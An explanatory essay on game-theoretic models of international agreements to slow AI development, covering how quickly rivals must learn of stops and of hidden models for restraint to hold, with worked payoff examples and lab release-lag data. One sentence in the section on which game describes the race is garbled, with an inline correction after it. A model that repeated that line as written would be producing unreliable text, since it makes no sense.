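# Verification and disclosure requirements for sustaining international AI development agreements

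## Why does an agreement to slow AI development depend on what rivals can see?

Under an agreement to slow AI development, companies or states that compete to build more capable AI would all hold back. Each party gives up profit or power by doing so and benefits only if the others hold back too, so the agreement depends heavily on what each can see of the others. Two of the people such an agreement would bind discussed the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, thought a "slightly slower pace" might be good for society but would need coordination. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, expected faster progress than Hassabis did but said he preferred Hassabis's timelines. When the moderator remarked that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology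 at a similar pace and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to the Forum's transcript.

Hassabis went further in another Davos appearance. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," according to Robert Wright's newsletter, as reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Some accounts, including Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, also quote Amodei as calling a slower pace "better for the world", but the World Economic Forum transcript and the one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute that line to Hassabis.

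The parties to an agreement could be companies, as in Chang's question, or states, as in Amodei's answer. Governments could also make the agreement and hold their own developers to it. Amodei thought the difference between companies and states mattered a great deal. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

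Their promises can also vary. Stopping means giving up further advances for good, pausing means halting with the option to resume, and pacing means advancing no faster than safety work allows. Chang asked about a pause, but Hassabis's "slightly slower pace" is closer to pacing. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported that by July 2026 he was proposing a US standards body and, if it found major risks, a coordinated slowdown among the leading labs.

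Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a promise to slow AI development will hold. Its central idea is equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each party, where no party gains by changing only its own. No court can enforce a promise between the United States and China, so it probably lasts only if keeping it is an equilibrium. A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a disaster that permanently ends every firm's profits, with a hazard that depends on how far the most advanced firm has progressed. A detection lag is the delay between a rival's action and the others learning of it.

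### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign numerical payoffs to the game to represent the view that nations should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they go on to argue against. AGI is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

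| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race, which gives them 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

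Even if A were certain that B was holding back, A would still race, because it would get 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. But inspection lets each party respond when the other races, and that response changes the payoffs. If the payoffs are monthly, a party that races in secret gains one extra unit for each month its rival fails to notice. Once the rival notices and races too, the cheat gets 2 a month instead of the 3 it would have had under the agreement. Retaliation therefore has to last as long as the concealment did to cancel the gain.

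This kind of retaliation deters racing only if the parties expect to keep interacting. If both know which month is the last, each will race in that month, since no punishment can follow. Both foresee this, so the threat of punishment also fails in the month before, and so on back to the first month. If there is no known end, patient parties can sustain restraint. But AGI may arrive and end the contest before any punishment takes effect. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models that possibility. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a larger prize than the second, and accelerating improves the odds of being first. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost that represents catastrophic risk.

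The report leaves the quantities as letters, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the first country to reach AGI receives 10 and the second receives 2, a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a 25% chance of being first, and the shared cost is 1. Two cautious countries then expect 6 each. If only one accelerates, it expects 7 and its cautious rival expects 3. If both accelerate, they expect 5 each. These payoffs again form a prisoner's dilemma.

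Now suppose the game is played in rounds until AGI arrives. Each country's interim return per round is 3 if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 4. The countries agree to hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate in every later round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, keeping the agreement is worth 33 and breaking it is worth 25. If the chance is 75%, keeping it is worth 7 and breaking it about 7.7, so the agreement fails. The two options are worth the same at 50%. A round represents the time between a breach and the other country's response. Quicker detection shortens that time, which makes AGI less likely to arrive before the other country responds.

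### When restraint depends on trust

The trust dilemma has the same two choices, but each side would rather hold back than race, provided the other holds back too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this dilemma describes a race between the United States and China to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. These are their numbers, again with A's payoff first (their own table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first).

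| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A does best by holding back too, with a payoff of 10 rather than 2. If A expects B to race, A does best by racing, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the parties can end up racing only because each fears the other will. Verification lets A see whether B is holding back or racing. As Katzke and Futerman point out, it does not change the payoffs in the table.

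A should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that B is holding back. If *p* is that confidence, holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is worth more when 9*p* is greater than 1, which means *p* is above one ninth.

The same calculation works for any table of this kind. Let *L* be what A loses by holding back when B races, and *G* what A loses by racing when B holds back. The threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*). In the trust dilemma above, *L* is 1 and *G* is 8. In the prisoner's dilemma, *L* is 2 and *G* is −1, because A gains by racing when B holds back. The threshold is then 2, or 200% confidence, so no amount of assurance is enough.

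The RAND model can produce either game, depending on how the expected gain from jumping ahead of a cautious rival compares with the shared harm from acceleration. The threshold is the gain divided by the harm. With the inputs used earlier, the gain is 2. If the shared harm is 1, the threshold is 200%, and because confidence can't exceed 100%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 3, the threshold drops to two thirds and the game becomes a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. That threshold still requires much more confidence than the one in Katzke and Futerman's table. If the harm were 20, the threshold would be 10%.

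### Which game describes the AI race?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence fails on its own premises. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. A state that sees its rival getting close then has reason to attack the project before it finishes. Developers are also most likely to lose control of the system when progress is fast enough to confer such an advantage. If they kept control, whoever commanded the system would hold domestic power that elections and courts could hardly check. If racing carries these risks, they argue, a state that trusts its rival to abstain has no wish to race. They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still support cooperation.

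The direction of this argument seems right to me-free arithmetic, but the low threshold leans on one entry in the table.

*Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "The direction of this argument seems sound, but the low threshold leans on one entry in the table."*

That entry is the payoff for holding back alone, and at 0 it is only slightly worse than the 1 for racing together. If a state set it at −20 because it expected a superintelligent rival to dominate it permanently, the threshold would rise from 11% to 72%. Katzke and Futerman give an example with an even higher threshold. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two disasters equally bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% confident that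 China would do the same. Adding the risks of war and of concentrated power at home would lower that figure by an unknown amount.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt how much the winner would gain. Rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, so the winner may never get far enough ahead to dominate. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still ties with restraint against a cautious rival and beats it against a racing one, so restraint is as good as racing only if the rival is 100% certain to hold back. The two authors warn readers to trust only the ordering of their numbers, and they suspect that the true risks are worse than their table shows.

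Abraham and colleagues at RAND expect AI development to accelerate for as long as governments believe that the rewards of being first outweigh the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse, and only adding cumulative existential risk creates a possible path to cooperation.

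The Davos remarks do not show whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, while Hassabis's "I think so" sounds more like a trust dilemma. But a player in either game would advocate a joint pause, since both prefer shared restraint to a shared race. The games differ in whether a developer would secretly continue once the others had stopped, and Chang did not ask about that. The answer may also change over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does while risk is low relative to the profits from scaling. Once risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

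Parties who cannot tell whether a rival sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma have some reason to plan as if it does. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance that the other side is complying achieves nothing unless breaches draw a response. Planning for this case requires closer inspection, which can expose military secrets as well as breaches.

### Proving a stop and catching a breach

A developer discloses by reporting its computing power and training runs, and outsiders verify by checking that the report is true and complete. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a breach, and views of how much an agreement needs vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, think that fear of the race itself may be enough to enforce an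 agreement. That follows if the race is a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma, verification without enforcement would only let the other parties know that they had been cheated.

Verification involves both proving that a rival has stopped and detecting whether it has secretly advanced. Fudenberg and Koh model the first task. In their model, firms start out racing, a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, it must account for the possibility that its rival may still be advancing, so longer delays make stopping first less attractive. Once an agreement is in force, however, each side presumes that the other is complying until evidence shows otherwise, so slow detection benefits a side that cheats.

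Proving a breach also takes different evidence from proving a stop. One undeclared training run is enough to prove a breach, but an idle data centre does not prove that a party has stopped if another may be running elsewhere. A rule on how quickly breaches must be detected therefore cannot replace a rule on how thoroughly to search before confirming a stop. A pause requires both, because the parties need proof that it has begun and, for as long as it lasts, a way to detect whether either has secretly resumed.

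## How quickly must a rival's decision to stop become known?

The answer depends on how much a firm loses between stopping and its rival noticing. Fudenberg and Koh calculate this loss for two firms that start with equal technology and advance at the same fixed speed, one unit of technology per unit of time, until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's technology improves. Both firms discount the future at a rate r, so a constant profit of 1 per unit of time that lasts forever is worth 1/r today.

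The hazard is set by the more advanced firm's level and lasts only while at least one firm is advancing, so a firm that stops alone is still in danger. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and each keeps earning profits from the technology it has already built. This fits a danger that comes from developing AI rather than using it, such as a system that begins to improve itself rapidly once it passes some unknown level of capability.

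### How far the race goes when each firm sees the other

Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and one has already stopped. By continuing a little longer, the remaining firm raises all its future profits by some proportion, but it also runs a small risk of losing them all. Call the proportional increase per unit of time its scaling gain, and the risk per unit of time the hazard. The firm stops once the hazard reaches its scaling gain. With a scaling gain of 0.5, for example, it would continue at a hazard of 0.3 but stop at 0.6. The discount rate does not affect this decision, because the gain and the expected loss are both proportions of the same future profits.

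This rule caps the race at the first level where the hazard matches the scaling gain of a firm that is tied with its rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove by backward induction, working out the last decision first, that no equilibrium goes past this ceiling. At the ceiling, a firm whose rival has stopped will stop too. So if both firms are still racing when they get there, each knows that its rival would see it stop and follow at once, giving it a safe future on equal terms. That is worth more to the firm than racing on, even in the best case, where its rival stands still.

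The race also has a floor, the level at which a monopolist (a firm whose rival never left the starting point) would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never lowers the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist had. The firms also cannot both plan to stop at the same moment below the floor, because each would do better to let the other stop and then continue alone.

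In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. For one set of plotted inputs, the floor is about 1.9 units of technology and the ceiling is about 3.5. The firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times, with the leader stopping somewhere below it.

The ceiling limits the race but does not make it safe. Suppose that a firm's profit is exp(αx − βy), where x is its own technology and y is its rival's. Each unit of its own progress raises its profit by a fixed proportion, which depends on α, the scaling gain. Each unit of its rival's progress lowers its profit by a fixed proportion, which depends on β, the competitive erosion. Suppose also that α is 0.5, β is 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.1 and rises by about half in each unit of time (0.1 × exp(0.4t)). With profits of this form the floor and the ceiling coincide, so both firms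 stop after 4.0 units of time, when the hazard has reached 0.5. By then there is a 63% chance that the disaster has already happened.

If the two firms could bind themselves to a common stopping point, they would take account of the harm each does to the other's profits. They would stop when the hazard reached α − β, which is 0.25. That happens at 2.3 units, with a 31% chance of disaster along the way. So even with perfect information about stopping, the firms race for longer than they would choose to together. People outside the firms, who would also suffer in a disaster, might want to stop even earlier.

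### What the first firm to stop gives up

Suppose that news of a rival's stop arrives at a rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always true, but it does not reveal when the rival stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh keep the exponential profits and hold the hazard constant at a level λ above α. This represents a race that has already reached its ceiling, where a firm would stop at once if it knew that its rival had stopped. Well below the ceiling, the speed of news matters less because a firm would carry on even if it heard that its rival had stopped. They plot the results for r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Because the hazard is constant, a firm faces the same choice at every moment except for the scale of its profits, so we need to calculate the values only for a firm whose current profit is 1.

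If both firms race forever, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β. The firm discounts future profits at r, and the hazard makes them less likely to arrive, which works like extra discounting at λ. Racing forever is therefore worth

1/(r + λ − α + β)

which is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. If both firms stopped now, each would earn 1 per unit of time forever, which is worth 1/r, or 10.

A firm that stops first gets that safe future only if its rival learns of the stop in time. Until then its own technology stands still, its rival's progress shrinks its profit at the rate β, and the hazard continues. If the rival never found out, the firm's profits would be worth 1/(r + λ + β), about 0.74, which is less than it would get by racing. But news may arrive at any moment, at the rate ω. The rival then stops, and the first firm keeps whatever profit it has left, forever and in safety. Adding its expected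 profits before and after the news gives the value of stopping first:

(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω)

The 1 in the numerator stands for profits during the wait, and ω/r stands for the chance of moving to a safe future worth 1/r. The denominator adds up the rates at which discounting, disaster, erosion and news reduce the value of waiting or end the wait.

Stopping first is worth the same as racing forever when

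(1 + ω/r)(r + λ − α + β) = r + λ + β + ω

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves ω(λ − α + β)/r = α. The threshold is therefore

ω* = rα/(λ − α + β)

With the plotted inputs, the threshold is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 units of time. A higher scaling gain or discount rate raises it, and a higher hazard or more competitive erosion lowers it.

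A simplified calculation shows why such slow news can be enough. A firm that stops gives up growth of 0.5 on a position worth 1.18, or about 0.59 per unit of time. In return, it gets a chance of moving to a position worth 10, a gain of 8.82. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the chance per unit of time is at least 0.59/8.82, or about one fifteenth.

These inputs violate one of the paper's conditions. Both the July version and Fudenberg and Koh's August revision require r to be greater than α − β, but r is 0.1 and α − β is 0.25. The threshold still holds because the value of racing forever is finite as long as r + λ is greater than α − β, and r + λ is 1.1. The stricter condition would matter if the firms could race without any hazard, since profits that grew faster than the discount rate would then have infinite value.

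### What the threshold does and does not guarantee

At or below ω*, endless racing is an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, neither gains by stopping first, and the disaster is certain to come eventually. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, however slow the news, because neither firm wants to race on if it expects the other to stop now. Slow news makes endless racing possible, but the firms may still avoid it if they can settle on a date to stop.

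Above ω*, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium of this example. Fudenberg and Koh prove this by contradiction, assuming some chance that both firms race forever. As time passes without news, it becomes less likely that a firm's rival is still racing but plans to stop later. Eventually, the rival almost certainly either has stopped already or will never stop unless it hears that the firm has stopped. The firm does better by stopping in either case, so it will not race forever.

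Even if a rival learns of the decision to stop in finite time, it may learn too late to prevent a disaster. With a hazard of 1, a continuing race lasts one unit of time on average before the disaster, so an average lag of 15 units is fifteen times as long as the firms can expect to survive. At the threshold, a firm that stops has only a one in sixteen chance that its rival will find out before a disaster, and it is willing to stop only because racing is worth so little.

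The length of one unit of time depends on the hazard rate. If the hazard were 10% a year, one unit would be ten years, the discount rate would be 1% a year, and an average lag of 150 years would meet the threshold. That lag is far too long for adequate monitoring. The threshold marks the point at which endless racing can no longer sustain itself, but an agreement meant to prevent the disaster must reveal a rival's decision to stop much sooner.

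The figure of 15 also depends on how the lags vary. Fudenberg and Koh assume that news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, so some stops become known almost immediately even when the average lag is long. Those early discoveries provide most of the benefit of stopping first. If every stop became known after the same lag, the comparison between stopping and racing would require a lag of less than about 2.3 units. A rule that releases developers' reports after a set delay would be closer to this fixed-lag case, so an average lag can be a misleading target for an agreement.

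### Why each firm still wants the other to go first

Even above the threshold, each firm would rather stop second, because the second firm keeps advancing until it learns that the first has stopped, and the first loses profit in the meantime. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose by holding out but each hopes the other will give in first.

Once the rival has stopped, stopping second is worth (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω). This differs from the value of stopping first because the firm's profit grows at rate α during the lag instead of shrinking at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the values below for the plotted inputs. For comparison, racing forever is worth 1.18 in every row, and an immediate joint stop is worth 10.

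| News rate ω | Average lag | Chance that news arrives before a disaster | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 15 | 6% | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 91% | 8.90 | 9.53 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 9.88 | 9.95 |

When news travels fast, the advantage of stopping second is close to (α + β)/(rω), which here is 7.5 times the average lag, so halving the lag roughly halves the advantage. But however fast news travels, while both firms race past the ceiling, each loses (λ − α + β)/r per unit of time compared with a joint stop. This rate is also 7.5 here, so if both race on for one average lag, each loses as much as it could hope to gain by stopping second. Since neither firm will hold out for long to gain so little, the expected delay before one of them stops shrinks in proportion to 1/ω.

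The technology still goes some way past the ceiling, because the firms hesitate before one stops and the other then takes time to find out. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the average overshoot that holds in every equilibrium. Their proof compares what a firm can guarantee itself by stopping at once with what both firms lose by continuing to race. It shows that if each firm learns quickly enough that the other has stopped, the chance that neither has stopped falls by at least a constant factor over each successive stretch of time.

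"Fast enough" here means much faster than ω*, the threshold of 1/15 for ruling out endless racing. With the plotted inputs, the proof works only if ω is above about 18.3, or 275 times ω*. The average overshoot is at most about 0.18 units at ω = 100 and 0.08 at ω = 200. With a hazard of 1, the chance of a disaster beyond the ceiling is then at most about 18% and 8%, respectively. Raising ω from 1/15 to 200 means making news three thousand times faster. Slower news might do as well, since the true overshoot could be smaller than these upper limits.

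At news rates between 1/15 and 18.3, both firms stop eventually, but the proof puts no limit on how long they take. A summary table in Fudenberg and Koh's August revision gives an expected overshoot of about 1/ω for all news rates above ω*, which is more than their theorem proves.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Both firms in the model know the hazard and agree about it. If one of them privately estimated the hazard at 0.4, below its scaling gain of 0.5, it would keep racing even after learning that its rival had stopped, no matter how quickly it found out. Developers who disagree about the danger may therefore need to settle that disagreement before better monitoring can help them.

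The hazard also has to end when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which capabilities firms have already reached remain dangerous, so stopping protects a firm only from the additional hazard that further progress would bring. The firm stops only once its scaling gain has fallen to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. With a constant hazard, λ′ is zero, so the firms in the worked example would never stop, even if they could see each other perfectly. The earlier example with a rising hazard has no ceiling either, because the ratio always stays below 0.4 and the scaling gain is 0.5.

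In this version, a higher level of background danger even prolongs the race, since firms have less of a future to protect. The assumption about how much danger remains after firms stop may matter most. A trained model can still be stolen or misused after its developer stops building new ones, and the larger the share of total danger that comes from existing models, the less firms gain by stopping.

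The assumption that news is always true matters less than it might appear, at least when both firms are past the ceiling. A firm that tricked its rival into stopping would then want to stop too, because the hazard exceeds its scaling gain. The lie would only spare it the risk of stopping first. False reports are a greater threat when the liar thinks its scaling gain exceeds the hazard, because it would use its rival's pause to get ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts from this danger, modeling a pause between two countries as a game in which each is tempted to advance in secret and monitoring deters them.

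With more than two firms, the ceiling still holds if every firm can see all the others. Each firm at the ceiling knows that the others would see it stop and follow, one after another. But Fudenberg and Koh derive ω* only for two firms, and delays probably do more damage in a larger group. If one of five firms stopped, the news would have to reach four rivals. If it reached each rival independently and each stopped on hearing it, the last would stop after about 2.1 times the average lag. Some might also wait to see whether the others had stopped, which would lengthen the delay.

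Extra firms may also make the race itself more dangerous. They do not in the basic model, because every firm advances at the same fixed speed and only the leader's technology affects the hazard. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises what they call conditional doom risk. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if the hazard depends on how many firms are near the frontier, one firm's exit would make racing safer for the rest, which might encourage them to race for longer.

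The assumption that stopping is permanent is the hardest to reconcile with a real agreement. In the August revision, Fudenberg and Koh argue that the cost of rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organisational capacity may make a stop effectively permanent. That argument might apply to a company that had dismissed its researchers and sold its chips, but it does not apply to a pause.

If firms can restart, the ceiling no longer applies. Fudenberg and Koh point out in the July version that threats to resume could keep a race going beyond it. The same threats could also support a stop below the ceiling, at the point that is best for both firms, because each would know that breaking the agreement would restart the race. But each firm would then need to know that its rival was still holding back, and it could not learn this from a single report that the rival had once stopped. *Cooperating against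 Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single, final decision to stop with a continuing choice of how quickly to advance, so what each firm can see of the other matters for as long as the agreement lasts.

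## How long can developers keep new models hidden before restraint breaks down?

How long developers can keep new models hidden depends on how dangerous the race is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of danger in which two firms can sustain restraint only if each sees the other's new AI models soon enough. Below that range, the firms prefer to race even with full visibility. Above it, each firm can rely on the other's fear of disaster to restrain it, without seeing its models.

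Each firm now chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum of one, so a firm that pauses can start again. The danger depends on a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions and rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard that may grow with how far it is above the threshold. The hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up, whereas in the main version of *Racing to Ruin* it vanished as soon as both firms stopped.

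Racing means moving at speed one, while pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g, which involves no risk. Profits have the same exponential form as before, with scaling gain α and competitive erosion β.

### When is pacing an equilibrium?

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, they grow at α − β, but the hazard begins. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and both firms prefer to race if the hazard is lower than that. Since the hazard may rise during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a joint race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard.

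The lower cutoff for the effective hazard is (1 − g)(α − β). Below it, either firm would abandon pacing, because a firm that races alone always does at least as well as it would in a joint race. The hazard is the same in both cases, and a slower rival takes less of the firm's profit.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from a leader's incentive to stop racing. If a firm is on the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that always races, it can slow to speed g. It then gives up (1 − g)α of growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the effective hazard is above the cutoff, this brief slowdown is worthwhile, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. Erosion does not affect this cutoff because the rival races either way.

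When the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate r is 3 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. A leader on the threshold faces a rival that always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races again, it gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. If it races from the start, it gets 0.3448. The leader therefore races, though it would pace if the rival were going to pace after catching up.

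If g were zero, the cutoffs would be α − β and α. In the earlier game, two firms would have stopped by mutual agreement at the first of these hazards, and the last firm still racing would have stopped on its own at the second. Firms give up less by pacing than by stopping because they keep advancing at speed g, so a smaller hazard is enough to make pacing attractive.

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms that start well above the threshold may not return to it, because they would have to forgo growth while they waited for safety to catch up, and the danger would continue in the meantime. With the same inputs and a constant hazard of 0.75, two firms level with each other would rather wait than race only if the threshold would reach them within about 0.085 units of time. A pause that begins late may therefore be much harder to sustain.

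The firms can also both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which this happens when r plus the hazard is less than α. An agreement that served the firms best could therefore leave everyone else in more danger.

### What is a hidden lead worth?

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, L, during which a new model stays inside the firm, earns no profit, creates no risk and is hidden from the rival.

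Suppose one firm secretly starts racing at time zero while the other keeps pacing. The cheat releases its first model that breaks the agreement at time L. Its rival sees the model and starts racing too, but needs another L to release its own faster models. By then the cheat has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close because both are moving at top speed.

The cheat's payoff, measured from the release of that first model and relative to its profit at the time, is

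B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) × ∫_L^∞ exp(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds

Here s is the time since the release, and Λ(s) is the total hazard the cheat has faced by then. The first integral covers the period when the rival still sells models it developed while pacing. The second covers the open race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the extra profit from the cheat's lasting lead. Joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) on the same scale.

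Each firm paces until it sees any sign that its rival has breached, then races forever. The longer new models stay hidden (the lag L), the greater the value of breaching, B(L). In the middle range of hazard, pacing is an equilibrium if and only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which B(L) equals the value of pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh give no numerical value for L*, but a constant hazard makes it easy to calculate. Keep α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and set the hazard at 0.75. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4. The first integral comes to (1 − exp(−2.25L))/2.25, and the second term to exp(−2.25L)/2.75. Their sum equals 0.4 when exp(−2.25L) is 0.55, so

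L* = −ln(0.55)/2.25 ≈ 0.27

Cheating would be worth 0.364, less than pacing, if the rival could respond instantly, and 0.444, or 11% more than pacing, if the rival never found out. The same calculation for other hazards gives these limits.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | Any |

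When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so transparency cannot sustain pacing, however short the lag. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to society.

At a hazard of 1 or more, a developer gains nothing by cheating, even if its rival never reacts, because the hazard cancels the extra growth from cheating, which is at most (1 − g)α, or 1 here. For hazards that rise with distance, the proof does not establish how long a lag is tolerable when the effective hazard is below the upper cutoff but the hazard itself eventually rises above it.

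Within the middle range, firms that see less danger need faster disclosure. Two developers who put the hazard at 0.6 could tolerate only a third of the lag that they could at 0.75. Faster safety progress has the opposite effect. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 triples L* to about 0.83, while lowering it to 0.4 cuts L* to about 0.11. (L* also moves with α and β: a larger scaling gain shortens it.)

These lags are hard to convert into months. If a racing firm with a stationary rival doubled its profit every year, one unit of time would be about 2.9 years and an L* of 0.27 would be about nine months. But the same conversion implies a discount rate of 104% a year, which is far too high for most companies. Lowering r to 1.1, close to the minimum that Fudenberg and Koh allow, raises L* to nearly three years. The claim that a limit exists seems much better supported than any particular value for it.

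A lag below L* also does not guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model at every lag and every hazard. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, since the rival then becomes the leader and sets the hazard. The firms still need to agree to pace, and a short lag only makes it possible to keep that agreement.

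### How long do companies keep models to themselves?

OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck's post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* Buck puts the lag for o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, at ten months. This counts from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*, to the release in September 2024. The two lags are only roughly comparable because they start from different stages of development.

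The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are more exact. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company began using the model internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on 7 April, but gave only selected partners access to the model, for defensive cybersecurity work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

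The public first got a model of that class on 9 June, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began, when Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Outsiders learned what Anthropic could do after six weeks but waited fifteen weeks to use anything like it. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, outsiders learn of a capability and get access to it at the same time. Learning of it matters more for an agreement, because a rival can respond to a credible report without waiting for a product. Both figures leave out the time before internal use, when Anthropic already had early signs from training that the model would be very capable.

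Developers never release some of their models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that on 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. The risk report disclosing the model covered the period to 15 July, so Anthropic probably began using it at least a month before disclosing it. Staff used it "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", its strongest model at the time with any outside users. Anthropic also said the improvement was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

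By November the gap seemed to have grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources described unreleased models at both companies as "far more powerful" than the public ones, and recounted debates over whether to keep future frontier models permanently internal. The sources are anonymous, and the report does not quantify the gap. But there is public evidence of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

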